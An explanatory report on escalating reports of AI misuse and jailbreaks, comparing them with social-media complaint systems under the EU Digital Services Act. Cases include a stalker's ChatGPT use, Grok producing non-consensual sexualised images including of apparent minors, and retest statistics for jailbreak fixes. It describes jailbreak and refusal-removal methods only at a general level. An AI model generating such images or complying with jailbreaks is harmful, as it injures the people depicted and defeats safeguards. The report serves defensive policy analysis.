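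According to the complaint, OpenAI closed the man's account in August 2025 after an automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company rejected his appeal the same day, but a day later it restored the account and apologised for a mistake. He kept using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts.

On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI's support address and to its trust and safety team, which handles abuse. She gave the man's name and email address, described what he was doing and asked for a permanent ban. Support replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The man's messages turned into threats, and in January 2026 police arrested him. He faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats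 and assault with a deadly weapon.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the company's position that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe had sent the email almost five months earlier.

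OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the reply from its support address. Support may never have gotten the report to anyone who could suspend the account, even though Doe had also written to the right team. Or someone may have reviewed the report and decided it didn't justify a ban. A rule requiring support to forward such reports would fix only the first failure. The second would require a more senior reviewer who could see the August flag alongside Doe's email.

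Going to court produced a quick and binding answer. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. But *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the man wasn't a party to the case, so he couldn't argue that the order violated his right to free speech.

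Developers face a similar problem with misuse reports, because if they banned everyone an outsider accused, a stalker could get a victim's account closed. They need to check the account's history before acting and give the accused user a way to appeal, but neither step justifies leaving a report like Doe's unanswered for months.

### Does ignoring a report reduce legal risk?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers leave some jailbreak reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. They infer this motive from legal scholars' 2024 warning that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence."

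SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI, has been cited as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 and later retreated from that support, while Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. The worry is clearly real, at least at OpenAI, but none of this shows that anyone ignored a report because of that worry.

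The inference also goes further than the scholars' warning. A developer that never tests its model has no record of what the tests would have found, but ignoring an emailed report doesn't erase it, because the sender has a copy. Negligence cases generally depend on what the defendant knew or should have known, and an ignored warning can be evidence of either.

Doe's lawyers count her email as one of three warnings, along with the automated flag and the man's own disturbed emails to OpenAI. One of their claims is negligent entrustment, which means letting someone have a dangerous thing despite good reason to think they will misuse it. OpenAI support replied that her report was serious, but on Doe's account nothing followed, which may help their case.

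A company can more credibly plead ignorance when nobody has warned it. OpenAI is also defending a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A prior report naming the gunman and describing his plans would have badly weakened the first argument.

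Fear of liability is therefore a better explanation for having no reporting channel than for ignoring a report that has arrived. It might also discourage staff from writing down how serious they think a report is. When a misuse report names both the user and the victim, ignoring it looks like the greater legal risk. The risk is less clear for jailbreak reports, because a plaintiff would probably have to connect the reported method to the harm. Doe's temporary order doesn't settle these questions, since it dealt only with access to the account and the logs.

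A reporter can use a developer's legal caution to get attention. The bank's analyst could send a dated report to the developer's legal department and keep proof of delivery. The lawyers would then have a reason to press for action, though they might also tell their colleagues to stop talking to the analyst.

### The missing numbers

Nobody can rank these causes without knowing how many reports developers receive, answer and act on. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the public and policymakers still couldn't see how quickly developers were responding to misuse risks. Published cases are a poor substitute for this data because people whose reports led to a quick fix have less reason to complain, and participants in the private bounties are bound by confidentiality agreements.

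Even a published response rate wouldn't show whether reports lead to fixes. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations for ordinary security weaknesses, such as exposed databases. In March 2026 the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of the organisations. Eight months later, about half of the most serious weaknesses were gone, but organisations that had received a report had fixed theirs at the same rate as the rest. The reports seem to have made no difference, which a simple count of fixes would not have shown.

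Researchers could make a similar comparison for jailbreaks by retesting reported and unreported methods over several months. They would have to use only fairly harmless jailbreaks, because leaving a dangerous one unreported for a study would be hard to defend.

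## How do social media platforms escalate reports, and does it work?

Social media platforms have handled complaints about harmful posts for much longer than AI developers have handled jailbreak reports, and they and their regulators publish more about the results. In the European Union, the *Digital Services Act* of the European Parliament and Council (2022), or DSA, lets someone whose report a platform rejects ask for a second review inside the platform and another outside it. It also requires platforms to deal first with reports from approved organisations. YouTube and Meta set up privileged reporting channels before the DSA, and both still run them.

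### One report, from flag to outside review

Suppose a woman in Belgium sees a Facebook post urging people to drive the Roma families out of her town, and reports it.

Article 16 of the DSA covers this first report, which it calls a notice. Platforms must give everyone an electronic way to report illegal content. The woman supplies a link to the post, her reasons for thinking it illegal, and her name and email address. Meta, which owns Facebook, has to acknowledge the notice. It must then decide on it without undue delay, though the DSA sets no number of days, and tell her the decision and how she can challenge it.

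Either a human reviewer or software may make the first decision about the post, but Meta must tell her if it used software. Facebook's own rules will probably matter more than Belgian law. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms were enforcing their own terms in 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025.

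If Meta leaves the post up, the woman has at least six months to complain under Article 20. The complaint is free, and this time Meta can't leave the decision to software alone.

If Meta also rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports nine such bodies in eight countries. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The woman might choose Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook and accepts forms in Dutch and French. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), its staff ask Meta for the post, and if Meta hasn't sent it within 30 days, they can open the woman's link and judge the post from there. They decide only whether Meta applied its own rules correctly, so she would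 have to take an argument that the post breaks Belgian law to a different body.

The ruling doesn't bind Meta, which has to engage with the process in good faith but can still leave the post up. If it does, the woman's remaining option is to go to court.

Early in the process, the woman could send the post to Unia, Belgium's equality body. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists Unia as a trusted flagger for illegal speech since November 2025. If Unia agreed with her and reported the post, Meta would have to consider the report ahead of ordinary notices. Meta wouldn't have to agree with Unia, and Article 22, which creates trusted flagger status, gives no priority to any later complaint or dispute.

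### How often does another review change the decision?

Users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The European Commission presents this as a success for people whose posts or accounts a platform had restricted. The reversal rate is weak evidence of the Belgian woman's chances, because she wants Meta to remove someone else's post.

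HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse, tested the process by reporting content it considered illegal. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026), gives some of the results. Only 57% of the content was removed, even after HateAid had used every available remedy. Because HateAid decided what counted as illegal, the platforms may have been right to keep some of the rest. But its success rate with internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, and disagreement over what is illegal wouldn't explain the fall unless HateAid had also changed what it reported.

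| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on restricted posts and accounts | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms, on HateAid's complaints | 2025 | – | 7.2% |
| Dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on posts left up | April 2025 to March 2026 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
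| Appeals Centre Europe, on removed posts | April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on suspended accounts | April 2025 to March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Outside reviewers side with users much more often than platforms do. But people tend to dispute only the decisions that look wrong to them, so this doesn't mean platforms get most reports wrong. Hate speech also makes up about two-thirds of the cases on posts left up, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases.

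The table leaves out most of the centre's work. It received more than 24,000 disputes during the year, about half of them within its scope, and made more than 10,200 decisions. In 72% of those, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default without judging the case. Most of these users wanted a suspended account back. YouTube argued that it was reluctant to share content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, The Sun (Malaysia) reported in October 2025. YouTube has since sent some content. People who report posts are more likely to have their cases judged, because the post is usually still online. About a third of their cases ended by default, compared with two-thirds of cases about removed posts.

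A favourable ruling may also change nothing. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, checks what platforms do afterwards. By its figures, which Eder and colleagues report, TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended close to 90% of the time, and Meta's platforms about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Some of these researchers work for User Rights and the rest for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but that wouldn't explain why Meta did so much worse than TikTok by the same measure.

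User Rights first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform reverses its decision before User Rights rules. The share is more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. When a platform cooperates, a clear explanation and an outsider's request may be enough. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a post calling for people to attack their neighbours could cause harm well before then.

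### YouTube's Priority Flaggers

YouTube launched its privileged reporting channel in 2012. According to Tubefilter's *Shifting Focus Within YouTube's 'Trusted Flagger' Program Has Angered Some Participants* (2021), it gave individual volunteers, government agencies and non-governmental organisations a tool for reporting many videos at once. The current version, the Priority Flagger programme, is open only to agencies and organisations.

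YouTube looks for members with expertise in at least one area of its rules who report often and accurately. They attend training and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and YouTube can remove those who report too little. Members get a direct web form, faster review, information about YouTube's decisions, and ongoing discussions with staff. The channel is only for breaches of YouTube's rules, so a member who thinks a video is illegal has to use another form.

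YouTube's moderators review programme members' reports faster than other users' reports, but apply the same standards to both. Google's *Transparency Report* justifies the faster review by saying that members' reports lead to action more often than the average user's. YouTube picks organisations that were already good at reporting, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the programme makes reporting more accurate.

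### Meta's Trusted Partners

Meta's Trusted Partner programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries in February 2023, according to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, is itself a member. Meta looks for groups that have experience monitoring social media and represent the people most affected by harmful posts. With some exceptions, they must be non-profits free of direct government control. Meta doesn't pay them for their reports.

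Besides getting their reports reviewed ahead of others, these partners can provide the local knowledge Meta needs to enforce some of its rules. For example, Meta bans false claims that are likely to contribute to imminent violence, and it relies on partners to tell it when a rumour in their country has become dangerous. Their reports go to a team that works around the clock and is supposed to put possible imminent harm first. The team can bring in a native speaker or the staff who write the rules.

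Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* describes one case. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of people in Haiti trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member, while someone called for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later. Meta took another eight days to assess the risk of real-world harm and remove the video. The case then went to the Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review its content decisions. The board agreed that the video broke the rules, but thought that after such a long delay Meta should have left it up as news. It also recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to Trusted Partners.

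Internews had been complaining about slow responses since 2019. Meta agreed to review the programme jointly but then withdrew, so Internews went ahead alone. Through interviews, surveys and informal discussions, it heard from 24 partners, covering every major region, about their experiences up to early 2023. Some reports got a response the same day, but almost all those interviewed had at some point waited more than a month, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews itself waited 232 days to hear that posts it had reported for inciting violence against LGBT people broke no rules.

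Differences in response time didn't seem to depend on urgency. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian partners usually heard back from Meta within 72 hours, while Ethiopian partners waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports about the Tigray War. When one partner reported posts that falsely described a man as a member of Islamic State, Meta replied that they broke no rules. It removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent a news article about it.

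Outside Ukraine, the partners who knew someone at Meta had the best experiences. They sent urgent cases to that person by WhatsApp or Signal, and some got refusals reversed. One partner depended so heavily on a single employee that it feared losing this channel when it heard about layoffs at Meta.

Meta replied that 24 partners were too few to give an accurate picture. The sample wasn't random, since Internews could approach only partners it already knew. But Meta keeps its list of partners private and had refused to tell the others about the review. Meta attributed delays before 2022 to the pandemic and said it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days. It added that partners who don't follow the reporting procedures wait longer. It didn't answer Internews's questions about average response times.

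Meta published some figures in February 2025, in response to the Oversight Board's recommendation.

| | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, accounts and other items reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent to the staff who write the rules | Over 40 | Over 600 |

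A median of about one day and Internews's account can both be true, because a median isn't affected by how long the slowest cases take. One partner told Internews that most of its reports got a response within five days and about a fifth took weeks or got no response, which is close to Meta's figure for 2024. Meta gives no maximum time and doesn't explain how it counts reports that never get a final response. It says complex cases take longer, so the slow fifth may include some of the most dangerous ones.

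The programme was still running in May 2026, when the European Commission published a study of trusted flaggers. The study found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, according to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026).

### Trusted flaggers under EU law

YouTube and Meta choose their own privileged reporters and can drop them. Under Article 22 of the DSA, national regulators choose the reporters, whose status is valid throughout the EU on every platform the article covers.

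The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires applicants to have expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, be independent of all platforms, and report carefully, accurately and objectively. At least once a year, flaggers must publish the number of notices they sent, broken down by platform, type of content and what the platform did. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), adds that flaggers are responsible for reporting any illegal content they learn of within their field. It reviews their status when the accreditation period ends.

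A platform that has received a significant number of vague, inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a flagger must send the evidence to the regulator that granted the flagger's status. The platform can't expel the flagger itself. If the regulator decides to investigate, it suspends the flagger until the investigation ends. It must withdraw the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions, but it must let the flagger respond first.

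Regulators had appointed more than 70 flaggers by July 2026, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation. About a third of those on the Commission's list deal with intellectual property, such as pirated films. The list also includes child-protection hotlines, consumer groups, an association of Estonian banks and an animal welfare charity. Flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive.

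Each flagger publishes its own results, so finding out how platforms respond means piecing together dozens of reports. The EU's public database of moderation decisions should make this easier, but flaggers interviewed for *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) had trouble finding their reports in it. One had sent dozens and thought that fewer than ten were there. Another suspected that platforms were recording removals of illegal content as breaches of the platforms' own terms of service. That would fit the Commission's 99% figure, though the figure doesn't prove that platforms mislabel anything.

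The same study, based on interviews with eight people from seven flaggers, found that a legal right to priority doesn't make reporting easy. Meta's form accepted 20 links at a time, so one flagger had to split up reports it used to send in a single email. Another platform allowed ten links and gave the flagger an hour to enter them. e-Enfance (2026), a French flagger, nevertheless puts Meta in the best of six groups, along with TikTok, Discord and eBay, because their dedicated portals recognise flaggers and track their notices. Snapchat, Google and Telegram are in the next group, with a special form or email address. In heise online's *Digital Services Act*, the consumer advocate Lina Ehrig said EU guidelines should specify how platforms must receive and process these reports. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

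### Objections to privileged reporting

CCIA Europe (2024), a technology trade association, complains that flaggers' expertise is uneven. It wants common standards for staffing or years of experience, and a limit on the number of flaggers so that priority remains useful. Flaggers told Sekwenz and colleagues that countries demand different proof of legal expertise. Common entry standards make sense because suspending a flagger deals with poor work only after the notices have gone out. The case for a limit is weak while flaggers send one notice in a thousand. Strict staffing rules could exclude small charities more readily than copyright enforcement firms.

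Another complaint is that flaggers do platforms' work unpaid. One organisation spent more than 200 hours over six or seven months becoming a trusted flagger, and another had no budget for the work. Internews argues that foreign aid in effect subsidises Meta, since governments and international bodies fund many of the partners who monitor its platforms. Meta replies that since 2021 it has given grants to about half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, though it says these aren't payment for reports. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received one. Direct payment from platforms would also be a problem, because flaggers have to be independent of the platforms they report to. A public fund, or a levy that regulators collect and distribute, would avoid that.

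The most serious objection concerns state influence over speech. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) argues that police should not normally be trusted flaggers. Police can already issue formal orders, which come with legal safeguards. If they were also flaggers, platforms might treat an informal notice from them as an order and remove lawful posts. The two free-speech organisations also fear that platforms check priority notices less thoroughly.

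The Commission replies that platforms alone decide what to remove. In its draft guidelines, it advises against giving the status to authorities that can order removals, and asks regulators to check that applicants are free of political influence. The interviews also suggest that platforms don't simply obey, since one flagger had a series of notices refused and had to take them to its regulator. But that flagger works on consumer law, and a platform might find it harder to refuse the police. YouTube's programme carries more of this risk because it admits government agencies and binds members to secrecy. YouTube says that it may look more closely at applicants from countries with a history of suppressing speech, and that it judges their reports by its usual rules.

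Finally, privileged channels may lead platforms to neglect everyone else. Flaggers send too few notices to delay the main queue much, and the draft guidelines still require platforms to process all notices promptly and fairly. Ordinary users also have rights to complain and to seek outside review without knowing an organisation. But HateAid's results suggest that the internal complaint, at least, does little for people who report illegal posts. Some flaggers make up for this by taking reports from the public, and one receives 90% of its cases through an online form. Others choose their own targets or help individuals only when they have time, so whether the Belgian woman gets priority depends partly on which flaggers work on hate speech in her country.

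## How do AI misuse and jailbreaks differ from harmful posts?

When the woman in Belgium reports a Facebook post, she sends Meta a link that every later reviewer can open to read the same words. She can also click it later to check whether Meta has deleted the post. The chemistry lecturer and the bank's analyst have no such link. The lecturer has found something a chatbot will do for anyone who words a request in a certain way. The analyst has found the results of conversations that only the fraudster and the developer can see. AI developers could adopt many of the platforms' practices, such as receipts and second reviews, but they can't settle most reports by deleting something.

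### A public post and a private answer

A post does harm when people see it, but a chatbot's answer about toxic gas may have only one reader, and the harm comes later and somewhere else. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, contrasts older platforms, which distributed content, with AI products, which create it. Potapov also warns that each company may see only one step of a scheme. Someone could write a script with one company's chatbot, clone a friend's voice with another company's tool and fake evidence with a third.

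This makes a second review harder. Appeals Centre Europe can judge a post by reading it. Someone reviewing the lecturer's report has to test the right version of the model and know enough chemistry to tell whether the answer would work. In the analyst's case, the reviewer needs permission to read a user's conversations, which outsiders don't normally have. Jane Doe's lawyers needed a judge's order to get her alleged stalker's chat logs.

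A jailbreak report can also be dangerous in itself, because a good one contains working instructions, while a report of a hateful post may only need a link. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Each step of an escalation adds readers who could leak the method, so it makes sense to give the method only to the people who have to reproduce it and send the others a summary and the evidence of harm.

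The contrast with posts is only partial, because people upload deleted videos again, and a platform that removes one hateful post may still have a general problem with hate. But the Belgian woman's own complaint has a definite end, unlike the lecturer's.

### Five possible fixes

Developers publish little about how long repairs take, so the speeds in this table are rough.

| Fix | Speed | Who it affects | Side effects |
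|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Minutes, once someone decides | One user, who may open another account | An innocent user may lose access |
| Update a classifier | Days to weeks | Everyone whose requests pass through it | It blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the new version | Other behaviour may change, and the developer has to test it again |
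| Change the product | Hours to days | Users of the app or feature that changes | People with lawful uses lose the feature |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everyone who uses it through the developer | All legitimate work with the model stops |

Doe found that the slow part of a ban is getting someone to decide. A ban also has no effect at other companies unless they hear about it. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies warn each other about people who exploit children. According to Potapov, Lantern has supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions, though that figure doesn't show how many were correct. The analyst could use a similar programme for fraud, because a banned fraudster can move to another chatbot.

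A new classifier protects against everyone who uses a reported jailbreak, including people the developer has never heard of, but it also blocks some harmless requests from other customers. Suppose a coding assistant gets 10 million requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers using the jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else would stop about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 100 for every attack. That may be acceptable if the attacks could shut down a hospital, but not if they produce rude jokes. The person who reported the jailbreak seldom sees the harmless requests that get blocked, so a developer that hesitates to add a classifier isn't necessarily ignoring the report.

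Retraining changes the model itself, which can help where a classifier would have to block too much. But it takes longer, and customers who stay on an older version get no benefit. A product change, such as switching off image editing or limiting it to certain countries, can be much quicker. However, companies often offer the same model through several apps and websites, and have to make the change in all of them.

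Withdrawing a model stops every jailbreak of it at once, as long as the developer has the only copies. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every user lost access to it, though presumably very few had done anything wrong. Withdrawal also doesn't delete the answers people have already saved.

### Several developers, and copies nobody can recall

The lecturer's method may work on other companies' chatbots too. Longpre and colleagues warn that some flaws affect many general-purpose AI systems. A likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Many products also run on another company's model and can inherit its weaknesses.

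A jailbreak doesn't always transfer, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. The other two were evidently harder to jailbreak, so a developer can't excuse its model's weakness by saying that models in general are weak. Each developer has to test and fix its own models, and a fix at one company doesn't protect users of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that people in the private bounties may not be free to warn a second company, because the confidentiality agreements don't clearly allow it.

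All five fixes depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model where the developer can't see it. The developer can't ban these users, because they have no accounts, or force them to use a classifier or install a new version. Users can also train the refusals out of their copy and pass it on. Potapov describes people doing this to build generators of child abuse material, which they sometimes sell openly.

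A report about an open model can still help. The developer can make the next release safer, companies that host the model for others can add classifiers, and websites that offer a modified copy for download can take it down. None of these steps recalls or repairs the copies people already have, so an embargo is less useful than it is for a hosted model. Publication can still cause harm, though. If the method unlocks something truly dangerous, the time before publication is better used to warn whoever could protect the likely victims.

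### When is a jailbreak fixed?

A post has either been deleted or it hasn't, but a jailbreak may still work occasionally after it has been patched. It is therefore useful to measure how often the jailbreak works.

Suppose a new classifier blocks a method 99% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For many harms one success is enough, because the attacker can save the answer and never needs the model again.

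Retesting has the same problem in reverse, because a single refusal when the lecturer tries the method again rules out almost nothing. If the method still worked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 attempts in a row all failing would be just under 5% (0.99^300). So after 300 failures, the lecturer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of retests.

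| Retests, all unsuccessful | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that recognises one exact prompt may block it every time, so a tester who repeats that prompt 300 times learns very little about slightly different versions. Attackers learn from refusals and change their wording, which raises their chances. But if account monitoring shuts out an attacker after 20 blocked attempts, the chance of a success falls from 63% to about 18%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

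A developer that closes a jailbreak report as fixed should therefore tell the reporter how many times it retested the method, on which version, with how many variations, and how often the method worked. The acceptable success rate should depend on the harm. A method that works once in 100 tries hardly matters if it produces insults, but it is still an emergency if it produces a recipe for nerve gas. The developer should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the classifier, and reopen the report if the success rate rises.

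Developers have to do most of this work themselves. They can run thousands of tests automatically, while an outsider who sends 300 requests about toxic gas is likely to lose their account. An outsider can more easily show that a repair has failed, because a few successful attempts are enough.

### Grok's sexualised images on X

Grok combined all these problems, and people could misuse it without a jailbreak. Its developer, then xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, belonged to the same group as the social network X. The state of Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that image editing launched for all users in December 2025, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. People replied to photos of strangers on X and asked the Grok account to undress the people shown, and the results appeared as public posts. The missing safeguard was a flaw,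 the requests were misuse, and the pictures were harmful posts.

Outsiders could measure the problem because so much of it was public. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images for its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The New York Times (2026) later conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also included men and children and used a statistical model to estimate a total of just over three million, about 23,000 of which showed children.

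Researchers had less evidence about the standalone Grok app because its users didn't have to post anything. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

Government sources in India told the Deccan Herald that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts after a warning from the ministry. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even where X had removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open it, so reloading the post's link is evidently not enough to confirm even an ordinary deletion.

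The company also changed the product, though slowly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January a post from the Grok account had announced urgent repairs to "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's account is a poor source for what its engineers are doing. On 9 January the account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, according to Nolan (2026). TechSpot found that this stopped only free users' public requests to the Grok account. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site and in its app, and the standalone app hadn't changed.

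*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the stronger measures X announced on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and each other, telling the chatbot that the person in the picture hadn't consented. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing sexualised images, but the chatbot still produced them for 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. Even if the improvement was real, a user who tried twice at the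 lower rate would have succeeded at least once about 89% of the time, if the attempts were independent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI's competitors had evidently found workable safeguards.

The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so their tests can't show how Grok would have handled it. The tests do show why a reporter has to record which app they used and where they were. A reporter in London obtained pictures of a colleague even though X had announced a block in Britain. That block covered Grok on X, and the reporter may have used Grok outside X.

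One company owned both the model and the platform, which should have made the repair easier, since nobody had to forward a report to another company. Staffing may explain part of the failure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also found that X had left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports under the DSA. Those reports are meant to address risks from a whole service, which complaints about single posts miss.

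Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, could investigate the pictures on X but not their creation in the standalone app, because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. It persuaded the company to restrict the app anyway. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law.

People also disagree about whom to blame. The US Justice Department argued in August that only the users were at fault, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. Virginia and Oregon blame the company, which they sued in November. Virginia argues that charging for image editing merely made the abuse profitable. The company replied that it had acted promptly and that it bans abusers and reports them to the police. Both the users and the company can be responsible, and X promises to "keep testing and adjusting" its protections as abusers change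 tactics, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*.

Fixing Grok wouldn't remove all such images from X, either. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform's problem with AI-generated sexual images extends well beyond one chatbot.

### The 48-hour rule

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of the U.S. Congress (2025) lets a person ask a platform to remove an intimate picture that someone published without their consent, whether the picture is real or a realistic fake. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

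The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, started enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026, four months after the worst of the Grok scandal. A violation can cost a platform $53,088. In its guidance, the FTC also advises platforms to give each request a number, tell the person whether they removed the picture and, if not, why, and use digital fingerprints to stop it from reappearing. AI developers could adopt the number and the explanation right away, and both would have helped Jane Doe.

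The rule would have helped only some of Grok's victims. Reuters suggested that full nudity or explicit sex might fall under the Act, so many of the bikini pictures probably wouldn't. A bigger problem is that the duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover new pictures. If ten users each ask a chatbot to undress the same woman, they get ten different files, and she may have to find and report each one. Fingerprints of the first picture won't reliably detect the other nine. Only a change to the model or the product would stop the chatbot from making more.

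The removal duty also covers only published pictures, and only on services that mainly host users' content or regularly publish intimate images without consent. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't obviously qualify. However, the FTC reads the definition of a covered platform fairly broadly. In a template for warning letters to "nudify" services, which digitally undress people in photos, FTC staff write that they have reason to believe the recipient is a covered platform.

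A 48-hour deadline for repairing jailbreaks would be a mistake. Deleting a picture takes seconds, so a platform can spend the 48 hours deciding whether the request is valid. A developer that had to finish a classifier in that time would probably block far too much or miss close variants of the jailbreak. Within 48 hours, a developer could reasonably acknowledge the report, try to reproduce the jailbreak, and restrict the riskiest accounts or features. It could then repair the safeguard afterwards.

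Speed is also an incomplete measure of success. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content in Britain within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X removes illegal posts.

### Matching the harm to the fix

A reporter can use the differences between these harms to decide whom to ask, what to ask for and when to escalate the report.

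| Kind of harm | Who can fix it | Main fix | Proof of repair | Reason to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful post or published picture | The platform | Delete it and any identical copies | Neither the post nor the file's direct address opens | It stays up after the deadline, or the platform misjudged it |
| A person misusing a model | The developer's account team, and the police if someone is in danger | Ban the user and watch for new accounts | The developer confirms the ban, and the abuse stops | The abuse continues, or a victim at risk gets no answer |
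| Jailbreak of one hosted model | Its developer | Update the classifier, then retrain if necessary | A low success rate over a stated number of retests, including variations | The method still works too often for the harm involved |
| Jailbreak of several companies' models | Each developer separately | A repair to each model | Separate retests of each model | A developer hasn't heard about it or won't act |
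| Product that makes abuse easy, as Grok did | The company that runs the product | Restrict the feature everywhere and delete existing pictures | Retests in every app and in the countries affected | The company deletes pictures but leaves the feature working |
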